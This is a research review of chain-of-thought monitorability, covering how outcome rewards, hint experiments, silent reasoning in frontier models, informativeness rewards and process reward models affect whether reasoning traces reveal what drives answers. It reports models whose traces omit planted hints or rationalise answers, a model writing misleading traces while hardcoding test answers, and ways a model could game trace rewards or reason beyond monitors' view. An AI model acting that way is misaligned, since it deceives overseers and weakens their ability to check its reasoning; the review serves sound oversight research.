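The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated exercises. They chose tasks on which the model's initial accuracy was neither perfect nor very low. The tasks include geometry, simple equations, matrix rotation, word sorting and small sudokus. For each task, the researchers used GRPO with 20,000 examples and traces of up to 1,024 tokens.

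CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Tasks that started with high scores tended to end with high scores. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

As the model's accuracy on a matrix task improved, its traces turned into general plans that named the operations without showing their results. In a more extreme case, after Llama-3.2-3B was trained on the logic puzzle futoshiki, its whole trace was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt.

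Yu and colleagues also trained copies of the model to answer directly, to test whether it needed its trace. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the copies without traces did about 5 percentage points better on average. On tasks where either measure ended high, the models with traces did 18 points better. This comparison supports the low scores with evidence that doesn't depend on cutting traces short or on another model's reading of them.

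It also fits the theory of Wen and colleagues. If a model can learn a shortcut from the question to the answer, a bad trace is almost as likely as a good one to end in the right answer (β is close to α), so the reward barely distinguishes the two.

On the hardest level of MATH, where shortcuts are presumably harder to find, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. So outcome rewards do not always lead to the declines seen on ReasoningGym.

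The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and size made some difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter model, SR generally rose, although CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. These experiments don't show whether larger models would do better still or would instead solve more problems without needing a trace.

### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise the scores. In the first, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions for eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They trained the model to imitate between 2 and 512 of these solutions, without the final answers, before starting reinforcement learning. The figures below are approximate scores at the end of training.

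| Expert traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with larger numbers of them. On the matrix task, the model now wrote out the matrix after each operation. A few dozen good examples can therefore have a large effect, at least on small models and narrow tasks.

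The other remedy needs no expert traces. Yu and colleagues added either measure to the outcome reward, so that a model received, for example, r + SR instead of r alone. Rewarding one measure usually improved the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its trace, which would let the reader solve the problem from scratch. They therefore also used a stricter version of SR that removes restatements of the question, and the scores still rose.

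Both added rewards have a drawback for monitoring. SR rewards traces that another model can easily follow, which is close to the training on traces that OpenAI warned against. CIR involves no outside reader, but a model could raise its CIR score by committing to an answer later, whether or not the steps in between help it reach that answer.

### Mazes and traces from the wrong problem

A trace can help a model even when its content is irrelevant. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

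The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly picks the cell that seems to lie on the shortest route, based on the distance already covered and an estimate of the distance left. Each trace records the cells that A* adds to its list of candidates and the cells it has finished with. A program can replay the trace and find any illegal step, so the researchers did not need a judge model.

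They trained one set of models on the correct traces. For another set, they swapped the traces between problems, so each maze came with its own correct path but the search record of a different maze. On mazes without loops, a model trained only on paths solved 10.0% of problems, and one trained with correct traces solved 79.9%. The model trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%, though none of its traces was valid for the maze it was solving.

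The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding only correct paths. The table shows each model's results on new mazes of the type it had trained on. Validity is the share of correct paths that came with a fully valid trace. All figures are percentages.

| Mazes | Traces in training | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after | Validity before | Validity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
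| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

On the mazes with random walls, outcome rewards raised accuracy by 33 points while the share of valid traces fell by almost half. A single illegal step makes a trace of thousands of tokens invalid, so some of the decline may come from small slips in otherwise sound searches. Such slips cannot explain the results for the models with swapped traces, which improved without producing any valid traces.

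Nobody knows exactly how the swapped traces help. They may give the model extra computation, or put its context into a form that makes a path easier to produce. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones. Puduppully and colleagues found that scrambled traces also helped a model, though they scrambled only the openings.

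These models learned what a trace looks like only from the maze data. A large language model has read a lot of text in which steps lead to conclusions, so its traces are more likely to be meaningful. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter language model on the three kinds of maze data, but this test still used traces they had corrupted on purpose. The experiments show that a trace can improve accuracy without being meaningful, but not how often this happens in ordinary reasoning models.

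### Monitorability as a "free gift"

Other researchers had reported that traces become easier to monitor early in RLVR, although the training does not directly reward this. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that this happens in some cases but not all.

They trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, that had already learned to write long traces. Most of their tests plant a hint in the question and ask a second model, the monitor, to judge from the trace whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is

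(share of influenced answers that the monitor flags) × (share of uninfluenced answers that it clears)

If the monitor flags 80% of the influenced answers and clears 70% of the others, the score is 0.56. A monitor that flags everything scores 0.

The table shows how much the score rose with different training data, averaged over both models. The early gain is the rise from the score before training to the best score in the first 300 steps. The late gain is the further change up to step 800.

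| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gain uses the best of several scores, so random variation alone would make it positive. The gain of 0.06 for science may therefore mean little, and training the larger model on science made its traces harder to monitor in some tests. The differences between types of data are more informative. Training on explicit instructions after the other types raised the score further.

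Monitorability correlated only weakly with performance, and sometimes negatively. The answers also did not seem to depend more on the trace in models with higher scores. These models gave more weight to the question while writing the answer, and often less to the trace. This could partly be a product of the test, because the hints are in the question. As a check, the researchers changed the end of a trace to see whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the monitoring score for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

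### What could explain the different results

Most of these findings can be true together. Some tasks need written steps more than others, and the theory of Wen and colleagues predicts that outcome rewards will improve traces mainly where unsound steps usually lead to wrong answers. This is the case in hard mathematics, where both Wen and Yu found improvement. A small model trained on thousands of versions of one matrix exercise can learn the answer without writing useful steps, and the traces deteriorated in that case.

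A model trained on difficult problems also needs to solve some of them. When Xiong and colleagues trained their smaller model only on hard problems, its average monitoring score was 0.21, compared with 0.36 for a mixture of difficulties and 0.39 for easy problems. They suggest that right answers were too rare for training to have much effect.

The model's starting point also matters. Xiong's models could already write long traces, while Yu's had received only ordinary training as assistants. The large effect of 64 expert traces suggests that outcome rewards can strengthen good steps once a model writes them but often fail to produce them. Very small models may have particular trouble. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used outcome rewards to train a model with 500 million parameters on GSM8K. Its accuracy rose from 33% to 54%, but the share of valid traces fell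 from 56% to 40%. They measured validity on only 45 questions, so the decline is seven traces.

The studies also measured different properties. CoT-Pass@K and the maze checker test whether steps are correct, SR tests whether they are sufficient, and CIR tests whether the model needs the trace. Xiong's monitoring score mainly tests whether the trace reveals the influence of a hint. With the swapped maze traces, the models needed traces to do well even though every trace was wrong for its maze. A rise in one measure is therefore not evidence of a rise in the others.

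The disagreement between Yue and Wen is harder to explain away, because both groups studied correct solutions to mathematics problems over many attempts. Their best evidence comes from different models, and both sets of evidence are limited. Yue's group read traces for only a few dozen problems, and Wen's relied on a small judge model. Neither group tested a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so their results don't show how outcome rewards affect the traces of much larger models.

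## The hint experiments: whether the written steps are the ones the model used

Yu and colleagues measured causal importance by cutting traces short. This method can show that a model needs its trace, but not whether something the trace never mentions also affected the answer. We can't compare a trace with all the real causes of an answer because nobody has a full list of what influences a large model. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic avoided this problem by adding one cause themselves, a hint in the question.

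### A planted cause

Chen and colleagues asked a model the same question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. In the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, they counted how often the trace mentioned the hint.

Suppose the question is which of four metals has the highest melting point: (A) iron, (B) copper, (C) titanium or (D) nickel. Without a hint, the model correctly answers C. The researchers then add a note that the answer key lists A, and the model answers A. If its trace reads "The note lists A, so I will go with A", the trace includes the cause of the switch. If it reads "Iron is used where things get very hot, so its melting point must be the highest", the trace gives a reason that did not lead the model to A without the hint. If the model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions and mentions the hint in 60 of those traces, the rate at which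 it reports the hint is 30%.

Some answers would have switched to the hinted option even without the hint, because models generate text partly at random. If 20% of answers switch when researchers add the hint and 2% switch when they only repeat the question, about a tenth of the switches are due to chance. The hint didn't cause those switches, so their traces need not mention it. Excluding 20 chance switches from the 200 leaves 180, and 60 of those traces mention the hint, a rate of 33%.

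The test is better at showing that a trace is incomplete than at showing that it is accurate. If a hint changed the answer and the trace doesn't mention it, the trace has left out a cause, however sensible it looks. But a trace that mentions the hint may still be wrong about everything else, because the researchers know only the cause they planted.

Models did not always mention the hints they used. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites the Anthropic experiment and two earlier ones as evidence that traces can omit what influenced an answer or justify the answer after the fact. In the metal example, the premise about iron's uses is true, but the conclusion is false. A reader who checks each step may be checking an argument the model didn't use.

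Chen and colleagues also tested whether outcome rewards make models mention the hint more often. Mentions became more common early in training, then levelled off. One would expect this when the reward doesn't depend on the written reasoning. Learning to work through problems in writing raises the score and may bring more of the model's real reasons into the text, but once the model gets the answers right, it gets no further reward for naming its reasons.

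OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In two training runs of OpenAI's frontier models, traces became more informative in the first training steps and then changed little. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI did not rule out a decline with much more training.

### Is a hint a fair test?

The main reply to these experiments is that a hint is unusually easy to use without writing anything. The model only has to copy a letter from the question, which it can do in a single pass through its layers. But when a calculation has more dependent steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down intermediate results. On this view, a model that doesn't mention a hint it used may still have to write out its steps on a hard proof.

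OpenAI's post gives a second reason to expect informative traces. Reinforcement learning in effect searches for the traces that best help the model reach a rewarded answer, so they should contain reasoning that helps. The maze experiments are a reason not to rely too heavily on this argument, because a model was helped by swapped traces that belonged to a different maze.

The evidence for the reply comes largely from OpenAI's 13 tests of whether a second model can tell from a trace how the first one behaved. Some plant a hint, as Chen and colleagues did. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions. For these, experts list in advance the steps each solution requires, such as the theorems used in a mathematics problem, and the second model has to identify the steps the first one took. These problems are closer to ordinary reasoning than the hint tests are, because the cause of the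 answer is part of the solution.

The paper behind the post, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that longer traces are typically more informative. Most of the frontier models tested did fairly well but not perfectly. Results were very poor on Scruples, which tests whether a model changes an ethical judgment to agree with the user. This fits the reply, because agreeing with someone doesn't require a long calculation.

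OpenAI also trained a family of models whose amounts of initial training differed by a factor of about 100. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more before writing anything. OpenAI found that a smaller model with a longer trace could often perform nearly as well as a larger model with a shorter one, and its trace revealed more, but it needed more computation in total. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was a clear outlier, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

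These results support the reply only indirectly. A longer trace gives the model more chances to mention whatever affected it, even if it did not need to write that down. A more direct test is to stop a model from writing its real steps and see whether it can still solve the problem. METR (2025) describes one such experiment, in which two of Google's Gemini models were significantly less accurate on hard science questions when they had to make their reasoning look as if it were about another subject.

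OpenAI also found that even long traces leave things out. When it asked models a follow-up question, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way, the traces they wrote before answering often revealed more than the original ones. The answers themselves helped less than these new traces. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but they suggest that some of the missing information was still available to the model but not written down.

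### What models can now do without writing

The reply depends on how much a model can do without writing out its steps, and that has changed a great deal since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published tests of this in December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes or so. For the models tested earlier, the limit was problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. The institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states in its abstract that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

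*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis from September 2026, gives a similar but less certain figure. It reports results on 37 sets of tasks, from arithmetic to chess. The model was told to give its final answer as the first token, and it produced no hidden reasoning. The table compares some of its scores, in percent, with those of the earlier GPT-5.5.

| Task, without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
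|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

The lookup result matters most for the argument about depth, because each lookup depends on the one before, and that should force a model to write out its steps. Astra followed chains of up to ten links without a mistake. It still did badly on sudoku and KenKen, where a solver may have to try many possibilities.

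The analysis summarizes such scores as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes. Astra's is hard to estimate because it got at least 98% on ten of the test sets, and there were too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The 31 sets that require only a short answer, taken alone, give a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers thought this was too high, so they added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. They think the true value is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour.

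The assumption is reasonable for the longest tasks, but it strongly affects the result. A reader of the analysis objected that nothing in the data supports it. The institute's figure is therefore more useful for mathematics. The scores in the table don't depend on the assumption.

The fitted curve shows something that a single horizon hides. If t is the time in minutes that a task takes a person, the estimated chance of success, after allowing for lucky guesses, is roughly

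P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.554)

On this curve, the model's success rate without writing is 50% for tasks of 18.7 minutes, 80% at 1.5 minutes, and still about 20% at four hours, though the imaginary tasks partly determine the last figure. Success falls very gradually as tasks get longer, so a task's length alone doesn't show that the model must have used its written steps. But for a model that has to be right nearly every time, writing is useful even on fairly short tasks.

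In the same analysis, the researchers also tested filler by adding the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each question, while still asking for an immediate answer. With 500 such tokens, Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* had shown that specially trained transformers could benefit from meaningless tokens, and this result extends the finding to a frontier model on real problems. Filler helped little or not at all on several other tasks, and it lowered the score on one.

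This also weakens the reply, because a model that needs a long trace may need it partly for the extra tokens rather than their content.

OpenAI's own tests of Astra had similar results. According to The Stack, the model's documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in how much its traces reveal compared with those of earlier models. Its score was also significantly lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Longer traces may still reveal more than short ones from the same model, but a trace from Astra is weaker evidence than one of the same length from its predecessor.

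The reply still holds for tasks well beyond what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. On a proof that would take an expert several days, the model has to write down some of its work, and what it writes early on shapes the later parts. But each step in such a proof may be one that would take a student half an hour, and the model can now take many steps of that size without showing how. Readers can then see the order of the main results but not necessarily how the model reached each one.

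### Why unwritten reasoning improves

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) attributes the growth of unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model and certain changes in architecture.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If it raises each probability to 1/2, its perplexity falls to 2. Developers have worked for years to lower this number, because models that predict text better also tend to be more capable.

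One plausible reason for the link is that people often write down results without their working. If a web page states the pencil problem and immediately gives 19, a model can predict "19" with confidence only if it has seen the answer before or can work it out in a single run. Learning to predict such pages better therefore favors silent calculation.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to have less monitorable chains of thought. Larger models trained on more data usually have lower perplexity as well as other advantages, so the correlation does not show which of these is responsible. This may not matter much in practice, since developers are pursuing all of them.

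An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once, whereas a looped transformer repeats some of them, which adds depth without adding text. According to a news report that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer. If so, part of its advantage comes from loosening the limit on depth that made scratchpads useful.

OpenAI expects traces to become less informative as models improve, although it describes its measures as imperfect. Neither cause involves a reward for hiding anything, so more of the reasoning would disappear from the text even if developers followed OpenAI's earlier advice and never trained a trace to look acceptable.

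### Rewarding traces for being informative

Anwar and colleagues propose training models to put the information back. They reward a trace for how much it tells about the output that follows, beyond what the question already tells. For each question x, the model writes n pairs of a trace zᵢ and an output oᵢ, as it does in GRPO. The reward for each pair is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [ ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

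Here |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens, and π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) is the probability that the model writes that output after trace zₖ. The reward is high if the output is likely after its own trace and unlikely after the others. Averaged over many samples, it estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

Suppose the model writes four traces for the pencil problem. Two contain the correct step 3 × 8 = 24, and the other two have 25 instead. The model gives the answer 19 a probability of 90% after each correct trace and 10% after each wrong one, an average of 50%. A correct trace followed by 19 then earns a reward of ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If the model gives 20 a probability of 90% after each wrong trace and 10% after each correct one, a wrong trace followed by 20 also earns 0.59. If the model instead gives 19 a probability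 of 90% after all four traces, the reward for 19 is ln(0.9/0.9) = 0, even if every trace is sound.

So the reward favors traces that the output depends on, whether or not their steps are true. It provides little training signal when the model would give the same output whatever it wrote in the trace.

A model could exploit such a reward with a private code in which, for example, an odd phrase stands for a certain answer. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how much training can change the outputs that follow a given trace. They also cap the reward at the level reached by the top quarter of traces, so that training improves the least informative traces rather than those that are already good.

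In one experiment, researchers first trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, which saves money but drops steps. They then applied their reward to see how many of the missing steps it restored. A judge model gave each trace two scores from 0 to 4, one for whether it contained all the necessary reasoning and one for whether a person could follow it, and combined them.

| Test | Original score | After shortening | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
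|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The training used science questions similar to GPQA Diamond, which probably explains why recovery was best on that benchmark. The original losses were small, and the recovery on the AIME was less than 0.06 points out of 4. A simpler reward for writing more tokens was also competitive in this experiment, so much of the gain may come from longer output. In the other experiments, rewarding length did not reproduce the benefits.

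Another experiment tested whether the model used what it wrote. The researchers added a trace to the prompt one passage at a time and looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before any shortening, only 42% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on GPQA Diamond had at least one such passage. That is low for hard science questions, although the other traces may still have influenced the answer through many passages with small effects. Training with the new reward raised the figure to between 43% and 46%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

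In the test closest to Chen's experiment, the researchers added a cue meant to push a smaller model toward answer B on questions of ethical judgment. The model chose B about as often as it did without the cue. The share of traces with an influential passage rose from 24% to 32%, again with a wide margin of error. The traces also became more than twice as long, so influential passages made up a smaller share of the text.

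Anwar and colleagues have better evidence on whether traces match outputs. One of their models had learned in earlier training to write misleading traces. It often described a general solution to a programming task, then wrote code that only stored the answers to the tests. After training with the new reward, its traces more often described what the code did.

A trace that matches the model's answer may still not report what caused it. In the metal example, a trace that justifies iron by its uses predicts the answer A just as well as one that attributes the answer to the note, and can earn the same reward. The method does not specifically reward mentioning a hint, so it could make traces more consistent with their answers without reducing the omissions that Chen and colleagues measured.

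## PRM800K: labelling and rewarding each step

The reward that Anwar and colleagues proposed favors traces that fit the model's output, whether or not the steps are true. A process reward scores the steps themselves. Researchers trained models this way before reasoning models existed. At first people checked each step, and later researchers used cheaper substitutes for the human checkers.

### Answer feedback and step feedback compared

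Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). The DeepMind team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two main ways. One version imitated complete solutions written by people. The other was given only five worked examples, wrote its own traces and trained on those that ended in the right answer, as in STaR. The team then trained reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each test problem. An outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. A process reward model (PRM) learned from human labels marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

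For each method, two people checked the steps behind 200 right answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Own traces with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
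| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Own traces with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Own traces rated best by the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |

Training on answers alone gave nearly the same accuracy as imitation, but more of the right answers came from reasoning that contained a wrong step. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly gets 6 masks a day, then writes "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12.

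The step error rates are rough because the two raters often disagreed. If we count only the mistakes that both raters found, the rates in the first two rows fall to 4.8% and 7.9%.

The outcome reward model learned only from final answers, but its scores agreed with the human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a good step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

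They also gave a safety argument for judging steps. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction could get more reward by steering the user toward preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when it happens, the assistant gets no reward for the action's later effect on their preferences. But the raters must then understand each action. For example, an engineer who can't lay out a chip can still measure how much power it uses, but judging each step of the layout takes an expert.

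### How people labelled PRM800K

In May 2023 OpenAI published a much larger experiment, on the harder problems of MATH, in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024). A model built on GPT-4 wrote solutions with one step per line, and people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI released these labels as PRM800K.

The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable. They marked doubtful cases neutral, such as a step that is valid but a poor idea. In the pencil problem, "3 × 8 = 24" would be positive and "3 × 8 = 25" negative. "5 × 8 = 40" might be neutral, since it is true but doesn't help solve the problem.

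For training, the researchers used labels only up to the first mistake. Without an answer key, a person needs to do about as much work to find that mistake as to decide whether the whole solution is right. Stopping there also avoids the question of whether a valid deduction from a false number is a correct step.

A PRM learns little from labels on obvious errors, so the researchers retrained it several times while collecting the data and mainly showed people solutions that it rated highly but that had wrong answers. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

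### From step scores to a choice of solution

After each step, the PRM gives a probability pᵢ that the step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these to score a solution of n steps:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose the PRM gives the two steps of a sound solution to the pencil problem 0.97 and 0.96. The solution's score is their product, 0.93. Another solution also answers 19, but through the false steps "3 × 8 = 25" and "25 − 5 = 19". If the PRM gives those steps 0.05 and 0.10, the solution scores 0.005. The product is biased against long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 each score only 0.67. Some later work uses the lowest step score instead, which would give 0.98.

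To test the PRM, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and checked the answer of the solution it rated highest. That answer was right for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% when an outcome reward model chose the solution and 69.6% for a majority vote. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The 500 problems later became the widely used MATH-500 benchmark.

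The PRM also did best on 234 questions from recent American school exams and competitions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, scoring 72.9% compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the vote. On the calculus exam, the outcome model did worse than the vote, with 68.9% against 80.0%, while the PRM scored 86.7%.

The two judges had trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison with small models. The small judges all trained on the same solutions, and the large PRM replaced the human labellers. Step labels again worked best. Outcome labels from the large PRM worked better than those from an answer check, probably because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. Part of the advantage of step labels therefore comes from rejecting such solutions, and the rest from showing where a solution goes wrong.

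OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". But in the experiments, step feedback trained the judge, and the researchers did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. They graded the chosen solutions only by their answers, so 78.2% is the share of problems answered correctly, not the share with sound reasoning. The study is strong evidence that step labels help a judge find right answers, but it did not test what happens when a model trains against that judge for a long time.

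### Labelling steps by continuing from them

Human labels are expensive, especially for problems that few people can solve. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with an answer key and a second model, the completer. To label a step, the completer starts from that point and finishes the solution N times. If its answers are a₁, …, a_N and the right answer is a*, there are two possible labels:

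soft label = (number of answers equal to a*) / N

hard label = 1 if at least one answer equals a*, and 0 otherwise

These labels measure a step's promise, or how likely the completer is to reach the right answer from there. Promise can be low for a correct step or high for an incorrect one. Suppose a fairly weak completer continues eight times from each of these steps.

| Problem | Step | True? | Right answers out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
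|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 packs of 8, minus 5 | 3 × 8 = 24 | Yes | 7 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 packs of 8, minus 5 | 3 × 8 = 25 | No | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 packs of 8, minus 5 | 3 × 8 is 11000 in binary | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 packs of 8 | Each pack holds 9 pencils | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |

In one continuation from "3 × 8 = 25", the completer might correct the error, and in another it might make a second error that cancels the first. The binary step is true, but this completer can't finish the solution from it. The false pack size doesn't affect the answer when there are no packs, so that step gets the best possible label. The remark about "2 days in a day" would probably get a good label too, since nearly every continuation would still double 6.

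More continuations can make the hard label worse. If a false step still leads to the right answer with probability q, its chance of a positive label with N continuations is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 10%, that is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Math-Shepherd compared its labels with human ones on 160 GSM8K steps. The hard labels matched 86% of the time with four continuations. With more continuations, they matched less often, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. Math-Shepherd still trained its judges on hard labels from eight continuations, because they were simpler to use and the resulting judges were about as good.

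The method labelled about 440,000 solutions, and the judges trained on those labels worked well for choosing answers. A version of Meta's LLaMA2-70B wrote 256 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, and Math-Shepherd picked a right answer from them 44.5% of the time. An outcome reward model scored 40.4% and a majority vote 39.4%.

The team then used the judge as a training reward, giving the model a score after every step. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH and from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. Training it with an outcome reward model instead gave 31.3% and 81.8%, so step scores added about two points on each test. The comparison doesn't show whether step scores would beat the rule-based answer check that DeepSeek later used. When the same judge chose among the trained model's answers to MATH-500, it was right 41.1% of the time, against 42.3% for a majority vote. The team thinks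 the judge was no longer good enough for the improved model.

### ProcessBench: finding the first error

A model can choose a right answer without being able to find the step where a wrong solution fails. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the ability to find that step, using 3,400 solutions written by 12 open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution or declared it free of errors, and at least three had to agree.

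Of the solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and, on two sets of olympiad-level problems, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The experts counted both false statements and missing justifications as errors, and the models are weak by current standards. But the Open Proof Corpus later found the same trend in stronger models, whose right answers also came with flawed solutions more often on harder problems.

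Zheng and colleagues scored each judge with

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions whose first error the judge located, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepted. A judge that accepts everything has a = 0 and scores 0. The table gives F1 in percent. The first three judges are PRMs, and the others are general models asked to review a solution paragraph by paragraph.

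| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork's 7B PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM800K-trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

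The existing PRMs did poorly, particularly on olympiad problems. Human labels made a large difference. Without them, the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored only 19.9 when asked to review solutions. The reasoning models did better still. They can work through a solution before giving a verdict, whereas these PRMs score each step directly. But the solutions in this test weren't written to fool the judges, and Huang and colleagues found that verifiers that reason before their verdict can be easy to fool when a model trains against them.

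In the Math-Shepherd team's own tests, judges trained on automatic labels were better at choosing answers to MATH problems than judges trained on PRM800K. The team credited a larger dataset and training solutions that were more like the ones being judged. On ProcessBench, the judge trained on PRM800K did better, though the two judges in the table also started from different models. This result would make sense if judges trained on automatic labels learn to estimate how likely a solution is to reach the right answer. That estimate is useful for picking an answer, but a judge that has learned to make it will overlook errors from which a solution can recover.

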